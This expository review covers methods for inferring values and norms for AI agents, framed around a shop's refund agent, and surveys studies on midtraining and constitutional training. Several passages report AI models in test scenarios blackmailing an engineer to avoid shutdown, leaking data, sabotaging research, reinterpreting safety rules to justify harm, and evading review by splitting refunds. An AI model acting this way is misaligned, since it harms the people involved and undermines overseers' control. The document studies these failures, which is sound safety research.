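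They tested it in two simulations. In one, a firefighter balances professional practice against saving as many people as possible, whatever the danger. In the other, a driver crosses a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, and weighs fuel, comfort and travel time. Training used 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighter and 7,000 for the driver. Across every set of weights tested, the learned rewards predicted which of two runs was better with at least 98.7% accuracy for the firefighter and 100% for the driver.

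The weights inferred for the firefighter were within about 0.002 of the true values. For the driver, the inferred weights were sometimes wrong, even though the learned policy chose the same routes. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on fast roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who only wants to save time chooses much the same routes as one who also wants to save fuel. The error is harmless on these roads, but if the driver switched to a vehicle that used more fuel on fast roads, a policy based on the inferred weights could recommend a slower route that the driver would not want.

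These conditions favour the method. The simulated people chose exactly as it assumed, so the experiments do not test what happens when that assumption is wrong. The algorithm also inferred the weights from each simulated person's full policy, whereas a shop would have only a sample of decisions.

The method also allows a large enough gain in one value to make up for a loss in another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a traveller who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, for a total of 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6. A slightly slower route scores −2.1 and −1.2, for a total of −5.4, so the traveller prefers it. This trade-off is reasonable for choosing a route, but a refund agent that weighed privacy in the same way would disclose an address if doing so saved enough time. The method represents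 norms only through their effects, such as the chance of punishment for breaking one.

### Rewards in language models

The comparison formula is also common in training language models, and it has the same weakness as in the clerk's case. If annotators choose the reply that protects an address in 95% of comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is 2.94. A more careless group with the same values might choose it in only 80%, which gives a difference of 1.39. If that group labelled most of the privacy cases, the reward model would undervalue privacy. The developer could include questions with known answers to help estimate how careful each annotator is.

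A developer can also run the inference in the other direction, and ask what reward a trained model's behaviour implies. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty, with some weight α, for drifting away from the model at the start of training. If training finds the best possible policy, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x),

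where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two replies to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = α [log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x))].

Suppose training raises the probability of a particular refusal from 20% to 60% and lowers the probability of a disclosure from 10% to 1%. The refusal's reward is then higher than the disclosure's by α(ln 3 − ln 0.1), or about 3.4α.

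The parameter α makes choices more random, as a low β does for the clerk, but the developer set α and so knows its value. Within a single reply, there is also no uncertainty about the next state, which is always the text so far plus the new token. However, the formula can't compare replies to different prompts, since Z(x) no longer cancels, and training usually stops short of the best possible policy. The formula also recovers the reward that training put into the model, which may differ from what the annotators, or the shop, wanted.

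## Inferring rules and social norms from behaviour

An agent that treats privacy as one reward among others can trade it away, so some researchers learn constraints separately from goals. A constraint forbids certain actions, and the agent pursues its goal with the actions that remain:

maximise J_R(π), provided that π never takes a forbidden action.

No gain in speed can then offset a disclosure. The agent still has to learn what is forbidden, and the clerks' log rarely includes that information.

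### The case for learning norms instead of goals

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah divides the problem of learning values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making systems better at getting things done. In his view, catastrophe happens when a system hasn't learned what not to do, so progress is needed there. If systems avoided disasters, people could stay in charge and keep improving them without first working out everything humanity values.

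Shah also suspects that norms are easier to learn than values. People often can't say what their values are, but children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Researchers can also test a system on the many norms that people already follow. He claims only that this approach is plausible and easier than inferring all of people's values.

One difficulty is that some norms require action, such as helping an injured person. Another is that norms developed among people with human abilities. For example, if a community encourages its members to say interesting things, a system with a superhuman ability to hold attention could do great harm while following that norm. Shah accepts that a capable system would very likely find ways around fixed norms, and that norms would have to change about as fast as the world does.

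In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that institutions produce norms and keep changing them, so she objects to treating norms as data that developers can extract. She counts as institutions everything from courts to a conversation at work about whether it was all right to leave the milk out. Even a written constitution needs people with the authority to settle what its general terms mean. She therefore wants AI systems to have normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts. She thinks they should pay particular attention to what people punish, because punishment sustains norms.

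However, a learner that infers norms from what a group punishes will adopt the group's bad norms too. If clerks shun a colleague who reports overcharging, the agent may learn to keep quiet about it. Some norms are also stable enough to write down. A shop that has prohibited disclosing addresses for twenty years has little reason to make its agent infer the rule from behaviour.

### A shortcut that nobody takes

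Suppose a caller has lost their order number. A clerk can find the order in seconds by opening the accounts of everyone at the caller's address, or spend five minutes helping the caller look for the confirmation email. The developer knows that the clerks want to close claims quickly, which favours opening the accounts. Assume that clerks would open them 80% of the time if nothing prohibited it, and 2% of the time, as a lapse, if it were prohibited. Before reading the log, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that opening them is prohibited.

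In the first such case, the clerk looks for the email. This was 98% likely under a prohibition and 20% likely without one, so the odds of a prohibition rise by a factor of 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. They started at 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so after n independent cases of this kind they are

4.9ⁿ / 9.

The probability of a prohibition is therefore 35% after one case, 73% after two, 93% after three and 99.7% after five.

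The result depends heavily on the assumed goal. If the clerks care less about speed and would open the accounts only 30% of the time, each case multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.70 = 1.4, and five cases raise the probability to just 37%. The log must also contain cases where the shortcut was available.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning applies similar reasoning to whole runs, inferring hidden constraints from the behaviour of experts who obey them. One method starts with the maximum-entropy model, in which runs with higher rewards are more probable. Adding a constraint removes the forbidden runs and makes the others more probable. If the forbidden runs had a total probability of q, each recorded run becomes 1/(1 − q) times as probable. For the shortcut, q is 0.8 and the factor is 5, slightly more than 4.9 because this version allows no lapses.

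The algorithm searches for constraints with a large q, which forbid runs that would serve the goal well but that no expert takes. Forbidding any run missing from the log improves the fit, so the algorithm also needs a criterion for when to stop adding constraints. The developer can provide one by giving each additional constraint a low prior probability, like the 10% above.

### Habits and lapses

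Clerks might also avoid the shortcut because they have never thought of it. Suppose the developer initially assigns a probability of 10% to a prohibition, 10% to a habit, and 80% to neither. If the habit also makes clerks look for the email 98% of the time, then after five cases the prohibition and the habit each have a probability of just under 50%, and a thousand more cases would not separate them.

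A rule differs from a habit in how people would react if somebody took the shortcut. *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, lists such counterfactuals among the features of ethical judgement that simple models of behaviour leave out. If colleagues object to 60% of breaches of a rule but to only 5% of departures from a habit, a single objection raises the probability that a rule exists from 50% to 92%. The shop should therefore keep reprimands and complaints with the log.

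Experts also break norms. If a clerk opens the accounts once, the odds of a prohibition fall by a factor of 0.80/0.02 = 40. After five cases of compliance, one such opening reduces the probability of a prohibition from 99.7% to 89%. If the developer had assumed that clerks never lapse, the probability would have fallen to zero.

The calculation can therefore handle occasional lapses but not routine ones. If half the clerks opened the accounts, it would soon indicate that nothing prohibited this, even if all of them would admit that they shouldn't. Only their excuses and the manager's reprimands would reveal the norm.

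### Obligations and permissions

In a small, predictable world, a learner can forbid everything the experts didn't do. Scheutz and Little do this in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* to learn obligations and permissions. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the learner records that action as obligatory. If their actions differ, it records each one as permitted. The agent then uses reinforcement learning only to choose among permitted actions.

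Scheutz and Little tested the method in a simulated supermarket that detects shoplifting, collisions and other violations. The demonstrator was an agent trained with a 50-point penalty for each violation. From 1,000 of the demonstrator's trips to fetch a basket, the learner inferred an obligatory action in 278 of 349 locations. It then completed the task nearly every time from the start, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. Scheutz and Little report that their agent never broke a norm. The design guarantees this if the demonstrators obey the norms and every action has only one possible outcome.

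No norm in the simulation requires shoppers to step north from a particular tile. Most of the 278 obligations probably just describe the demonstrator's usual route, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the learner may mistake the best action for a duty. At a refund desk, the same method would turn many habits into duties. It would also treat disclosing an address as permitted if one clerk had done so once in a situation where others refused. It permits nothing in a state that no demonstrator reached, and almost any new conversation with a customer would be such a state.

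Their other algorithm looks for more general duties by comparing whole shopping trips. It finds the locations the trips share and identifies which facts changed between one shared location and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point hold a basket, put food in it, pay, and reach the exit. The algorithm therefore mixes norms, such as paying, with goals, such as filling the basket.

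### Rules about time

Paying before leaving is a rule about the order of events, which a single state may not show. Linear temporal logic can express such rules. G p means that p is true now and at every later step, F p means that p is true now or at some later step, and X p means that p is true at the next step. The formula p U q means that q will happen eventually and p stays true until then. The refund agent's rules might include G(¬disclose) ("never disclose another customer's order") and G(large → F manager) ("a manager eventually sees every claim above £200").

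*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a care robot that should help a patient only while the patient consents. The patient occasionally signals a change of mind, so the robot has to remember the latest signal. The researchers generated examples of correct behaviour and gave them to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. In each of 500 trials, the resulting agent did the wrong thing at 30% to 70% of steps, while guessing would be wrong at about half.

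This failure follows from how Kasenberg and colleagues set up the test. The state included a signal only at the step when the patient gave it, so no reward based on the state could produce the right behaviour. Adding the latest signal to the state would solve the problem, but they argue that a designer who knows which part of the history to add practically knows the norm already.

Their alternative method searches for a short formula that the experts obey much better than a random agent would. It measures how badly a run breaks a formula by counting the steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy it, with later steps counting for less. Ignoring that discount, suppose the clerks never disclose an order and a random agent does so at three steps per conversation. "Never disclose" then scores 0 − 3 = −3, the clerks' count minus the random agent's, where lower is better. A rule that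 nobody could break scores 0, so it ranks below "never disclose".

This score does not filter out habits, since clerks who always answer before noon also differ from a random agent. Someone must also define "disclose" for the algorithm. However, a manager can read the resulting formula and delete the rule about noon, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

### Changing contexts and conflicting norms

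Some norms apply only in certain circumstances. A domestic robot should consider privacy before it enters a bathroom, for example, but not before it enters a kitchen. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give each norm its own reward function and learn when each one matters. In one version, the agent maximises the total of

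φ₀R₀ + φ₁R₁ + … + φ_K R_K,

where R₀ is the reward for the task, the other R's are the rewards for K norms, and the weights φ depend on the state and the context. The weights always sum to 1.

Here, context means conditions that the agent can't influence, such as the weather for a car or the Christmas rush for a shop. The agent doesn't have to predict these conditions, so planning takes much less computation. With |S| states, |C| contexts and |N| norms, the computation for a planning step grows with |N||S|² instead of (|S||C|)². Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 contexts, so with five norms the computation falls by a factor of about 200,000. Guo and colleagues report success with a simulated waiter that heads for the kitchen, serves guests who want something and avoids disturbing the others.

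A customer's anger would not count as context, because the agent's replies affect it. The weights sum to 1, so when a politeness norm becomes active, other rewards lose weight, possibly including the one for privacy.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose a shop promises an answer within a day, but a clerk can meet the deadline only by disclosing another customer's order. Scheutz and Little describe earlier work in which they gave each norm a weight. When an agent can't obey every norm, it breaks those with the smallest total weight, for as short a time as possible. The weights can be inferred from behaviour. If clerks miss the deadline rather than disclose the order, they must give privacy more weight than punctuality.

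But that choice shows only which of the two norms weighs more. If privacy has a weight of 5 and two lesser norms have weights of 3 each, the agent will disclose the order to keep both lesser norms, because their combined weight is 6. A shop that wants privacy to always prevail should explicitly rank it above the others.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

An agent that has learned to send claims above £200 to a manager could avoid the manager by splitting a £300 claim into two refunds of £150. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this kind of behaviour "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn reward.

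If splitting claims would have saved the clerks time and they never did it, a limit on the total refund for each order becomes more probable than a limit on each payment. The learner can infer this only if the limit on each order is among its candidate rules.

An agent can also obey a rule when it should make an exception. A rule against entering private homes should not stop a robot from rescuing someone from a fire. Arnold and Scheutz use "spirit of norms" to mean the often unstated criteria for following a norm as circumstances change, such as when a bartender briefly has to bring a child into a rowdy bar. Alcaraz gives a reinforcement learning agent advisers that weigh arguments about whether a norm applies, and extracts those arguments from data automatically. But a log that contains no exceptions offers little evidence of when the clerks would make one.

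### NormGym: learning the norms of an unfamiliar group

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have the normative competence that Hadfield, a co-author, calls for. A newcomer joins a group on a grid that represents a public place, such as a café or library. The group has 6 to 10 members, including the newcomer, and one hidden norm. Each member has an errand, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. Any member can break the norm, but a red X then marks the offender for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation.

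The 50 norms are arbitrary, so models can't rely on customs they learned in training. Twelve restrict access, such as requiring everyone to leave through the left door. Eleven govern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen set the shape of a queue, and eleven allocate shared resources, such as seats assigned by shirt colour. Researchers call such norms silly rules, a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which argues that agents will often have to learn human rules and will need models of how rule systems work.

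The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other member ignores the norm. After each step, the model can revise its written guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze this guess and run three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place. The shortest route always breaks the norm. Task success is the share of goals completed, and joint success is the share of episodes in which the newcomer completes both goals without breaking the norm.

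The table gives results for the café, in per cent. The first four columns of figures and "All norms" show joint success.

| Model | Access | Procedure | Queues | Allocation | All norms | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 90.3 |
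| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 99.7 |

Four smaller open-weight models, including Ministral-3-8B, achieved at most 3.3% joint success. Opus 5 still achieved 51.3% in unfamiliar places, so what it had learned mostly carried over.

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than obeying it. For now, this is a good reason for a shop to state the norms it can, even if Hadfield is right about the long run.

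People reached 88%, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms. Fifty people tried two norms each, so each norm got about four attempts. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve these tasks, but not that a typical person does better than Opus 5.

The models' written statements improved mainly during the first 50 steps. They improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw others penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that members must not move near anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other members made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised its belief only when it was penalised itself.

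The set-up may explain some of this difference. The model's own penalties were described in words in the prompt, while other members' penalties appeared as marks in the image. The model's memory also held only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier ones that involved a penalty. Still, the pattern is worrying for a refund agent. If it learns the privacy rule only from its own reprimands, it will disclose some customers' details before it learns the rule.

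Li and colleagues also checked whether models just copy habits. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other members an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still followed six of them perfectly. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the forbidden door. Opus 5 also invented rules. In its final statements, 43% of the rules had no basis in the actual norm or the instructions.

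The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another member's move broke the norm raised its accuracy on those judgments from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success in the full test stayed at zero. Training it both to judge moves and to choose compliant ones raised joint success from zero to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes. Task success also rose, from 23.5% to 44.1%, so some of the gain in joint success may come from finishing more errands. Even after training, watching others barely changed the model's beliefs.

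Penalties alone also worked poorly. The researchers trained a simple reinforcement learner from scratch on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, it completed every task but had only 6.7% joint success. With penalties, joint success was 8.0% and task success fell to 10.7%, because the learner spent more than half its steps waiting. In a test that counted only violations, this waiting would have looked like good conduct.

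NormGym is easier than real work in some ways, because each group has one fixed norm and marks every violation publicly and immediately. At a refund desk, a complaint about a disclosed address may arrive weeks later or never.

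## Teaching language models the reasons behind the examples

A log records what clerks did but rarely why, and the same actions can fit several principles. Suppose the clerks turn away everyone who asks about another customer's order. They may think that order details belong to whoever paid, or that a shop should never help one person find another. Then a woman asks for the delivery address of a gift she bought for her former husband, who has moved and redirected the parcel. An agent that learned the first principle will give her his new address, while an agent that learned the second will refuse.

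A longer log of the same kind would not help, because by Bayes' rule, if both principles predict every logged action equally well, the odds between them don't change. The developer can add cases where the principles disagree, or shift the starting odds by teaching the model the reasons behind the examples. Neural networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule, but two studies that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in May 2026 suggest that reasons can change what a model learns from examples.

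### One set of examples, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with opinions about cheese. The examples were chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these tastes because they value affordable things or because they value American things.

The researchers wrote two model specifications, which are statements of how a model should behave (some developers call them constitutions). They justified the cheese preferences by affordability in one and by attachment to America in the other. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different specification. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

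The two copies diverged when asked about topics other than cheese. The affordability copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed these values less strongly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They point out that documents in praise of America might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. To isolate the joint effect, they calculated

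(T_both − T_cheese) − (T_documents − T_neither),

where T is how often a model expresses the value after each kind of training. A positive result means that the documents have more effect when the cheese examples follow them. Of the twelve results (two values for each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. Mistral-Nemo had the largest effect for affordability, 0.20, but only 0.01 for America. Llama had −0.04 for affordability and 0.16 for America. Each result came from a single training run, so some of this variation may be chance, but a developer shouldn't assume that the cheese result will carry over to a new model.

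### Documents first, demonstrations second

Model spec midtraining adds a stage to the usual training sequence:

1. The developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict general text but not to act as an assistant.
2. A language model writes a large and varied set of documents that discuss the specification, and the developer trains the base model to predict them. They look like ordinary writing and contain no conversations between a user and an assistant.
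3. The developer fine-tunes the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification requires. This stage is the familiar cloning of demonstrations.

For the refund agent, the documents might include a trainee's notes on why clerks won't confirm an order to a spouse, or a news story about a man who traced his former wife through a parcel. A shop that buys a finished model usually has no access to the base model, so it could not easily add this stage itself.

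Li and colleagues tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model manages a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, whereas the test involved long documents, tools and a temptation that the model had to discover for itself.

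Li and colleagues mainly compared midtraining with deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2024. In its first stage, a model gets the specification in its prompt, reasons about which parts apply, and then answers. The developer keeps the good answers, removes the specification from the prompts, and trains the model on both the reasoning and the answers. This teaches the model to recall and apply the specification without having it in the prompt. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with another model scoring the answers against the specification. Li and colleagues used only the first stage as their baseline, so their results do not show that midtraining beats the full method.

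The table gives the percentage of test runs in which each model took a harmful action. Baines and colleagues later re-measured the models the original team had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

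Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning, starting from the released midtrained models, and got 6% for Qwen2.5-32B and 11% for Qwen3-32B, so this part of the study replicates well. On both models, midtraining followed by examples without reasoning also did better than the deliberative-alignment baseline. That could be useful to developers who avoid training directly on a model's reasoning because they want to monitor it for problems.

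The advantage of midtraining depends on how many demonstrations the developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed a fortieth of the demonstrations to get about the same result as without it. Qwen3-32B needed a sixtieth when the demonstrations contained no reasoning and a tenth when they did. With the largest set of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with or without midtraining. Both versions took almost no harmful actions, so either the advantage had vanished or the test had become too easy to detect it.

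These percentages count harmful actions and don't measure whether the agent did its job. A model might blackmail less often only because it has forgotten how to send email. A Google DeepMind team ran into this problem in June 2026, when it adapted the same methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents often damaged the model's abilities, so the team had to distinguish cases where the model refused to use a tool from cases where it had forgotten how. Starting from a model not yet trained to chat seemed to help. A shop should likewise check that an agent with fewer privacy breaches still settles ordinary claims.

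### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

If documents can teach a specification, developers can test what it should contain. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split each rule into many detailed subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three produced the same amount of training data.

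Compared with the bare rules, both longer versions reduced harmful actions and what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. A refund agent would do this if it decided that a delivery date is not a customer's personal information. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%.

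A reason may help because it covers cases that the rule's writer did not foresee, such as a request from a landlord when the subrules mention only spouses. The advantage of subrules is that a manager can check whether the agent obeyed them. Both longer versions did better than bare rules in the experiment, so the results don't show which one the shop should choose.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from reasons. They taught a 20-billion-parameter model the same five rules in three ways, each with its own constitution. One constitution gave no reasons, one stated that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a rule about supporting America. They then rewarded the models during training for breaking some of the rules. The reasons made little difference to how much the models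 broke them, and models from all three groups argued in similar ways that the rules did not apply.

This doesn't refute the earlier comparison. Loyalty to one country is an odd reason for avoiding harm, and a better reason might have worked better. The study also used only one model and one initial training run per constitution. But it does test what happens when rewards favour breaking the rules, which Li and colleagues did not. A shop could create such rewards by accident if it trained its agent on customer ratings, because a caller who gets an address will probably rate the conversation highly. The shop should correct the reward rather than rely on an explanation of the privacy rule to counteract it.

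### Refusals with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with a failure in Anthropic's own models. In one test, an agent reads in a company's email that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

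The researchers traced this to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools, so it offered little guidance for an agent with access to email. They think the model then fell back on what it had learned from general text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

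The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which an assistant had a chance to do something unethical to achieve its goal. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant did so. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest and measured its average rate of harmful actions in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right decision.

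In the next version, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt while the model wrote its replies, then removed it before training. The best instruction told the model to be open about its uncertainty, respect established rules, object to rules it found unjust, and leave the final decision to people. The model still declined every temptation, but now discussed the ethical reasons. Training on these replies reduced harmful actions to about 3%, and enlarging the set to about 85 million tokens reduced them to about 1%.

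The number of examples does not explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. The decision was also the same in both versions, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the content of the replies matters beyond the decision. However, the instruction may have changed other things besides the reasons. For instance, a reply that openly raises objections also demonstrates a different course of action from one that does the task without raising them.

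Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model writes for the user. For all of these datasets, they turned off extended thinking, the private working some models produce before they answer.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble a test makes the test less informative, because the model may improve only on those scenarios. The researchers therefore built a very different set of scenarios, which they call "difficult advice". In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

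In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. The current limit is 10% of capacity, and attackers are exploiting the time staff take to approve larger measures. The assistant declines to choose a new limit. It asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, suggests faster approval for measures that are easy to reverse, and recommends involving the people responsible for operations.

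Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced harmful actions about as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios did not improve that score.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like scenarios.

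A shop could write similar examples from the point of view of its staff. A new clerk might ask what to do about a caller who is crying and wants her sister's delivery address. The reply would explain why the clerk should not give it out, and suggest offering to pass on a message. No one has tested whether this would improve the agent's own handling of such callers, but trying it would take little effort.

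The researchers generated the advice in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, a model invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult and fairly serious problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude revised the message, for example to make it sound more like something a person would write.
5. Claude wrote a reply, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
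6. Claude reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better.

They then repeated the training with individual steps left out. The full process had lowered the rate of harmful actions from 22% to about 1%. Without the revision of the user's message in step 4, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the rewritten reply in step 6, it was 19%, so 18 of the 21 percentage points of improvement depended on that rewrite.

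This result is a little puzzling, because a temporary instruction without any rewriting had been enough for the test-like scenarios. The quality of a reply may matter more when the examples are less like the test. The ablation also does not show which improvement in the rewritten replies was responsible, since they may have contained better reasons, better advice, or both.

Google DeepMind used a similar process and reached a similar practical conclusion. Its team advises developers on a budget to save their best model for criticising and rewriting replies. Fine-tuning on the resulting conversations helped in all four of the team's safety tests, even though the tests were unlike the training data. In one, the model acted as a therapist for a client whose delusions grew over several turns, and in another, a tool-using agent had strong incentives to break its constraints.

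The same team found that generated examples can teach unintended habits. It generated many examples of a model asking for clarification when a request was unclear. The model trained on them began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable alone, but together they made asking for clarification look like the right response to every request. The team now has a language model look for patterns in batches of examples, merges those patterns, and counts how often each one occurs in a larger sample. A developer generating privacy examples could use this check to make sure they don't all end in a refusal.

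### Training on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried teaching the constitution more directly. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents, much as Li and colleagues did in their midtraining stage. Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, wrote and revised drafts, and scored them for agreement with the constitution. The most useful documents imitated ordinary text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution as a student might in an essay.

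To compare formats, the researchers converted the documents into chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer facts about it than models trained on the chats. The researchers suspect that a base model has already learned to pick up facts from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant invents things.

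Researchers also generated fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. A story's narration can explain why a character acts as it does, which a record of actions can't. One set of about 12,000 stories portrayed good mental health, with characters who set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. Adding them to the other documents reduced the rate of harmful actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

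The best combination of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The efficiency of this method is hard to compare with that of the 3 million tokens of advice because the two experiments started from different models. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4, which already had safety training, on the advice. They trained a base model on the documents and afterwards gave it only generic chat training.

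Google DeepMind's results with documents were more mixed. The team spent many weeks without success, and its final version improved scores on most but not all of the safety tests. Its models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, but a high recall score alone would be weak evidence of good conduct.

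### When later training pulls in another direction

Reinforcement learning usually follows these stages, and it could undo what the documents and examples taught. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had trained on constitutional documents and then on generic examples, high-quality examples of harmless conduct, or examples of questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead, and their scores kept improving.

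In that experiment, the later rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Khursheed and colleagues found that constitutional training did not stop their model from learning to cheat under such rewards.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI studied an intermediate case, where the later training neither rewarded nor punished the lesson in the documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy had no such training. The researchers then trained all three copies to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems.

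In multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both did at least as well as no documents. In tests of agents, the three copies scored about the same on average. The researchers suggest that any discussion of misbehaviour may make the subject more noticeable to the model, which could help it learn from later training. These results are a reason for caution about documents in general, but they do not directly test the methods of Li or Kutasov, because OpenAI's documents described fictional scenarios instead of a specification and the models had no safety training afterwards.

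Baines and colleagues studied a more ordinary threat, a few bad demonstrations. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews, and can either follow a charter that favours crews that have had less work or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model on documents about the charter and on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost favoured the same crew. The model then followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflict. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts.

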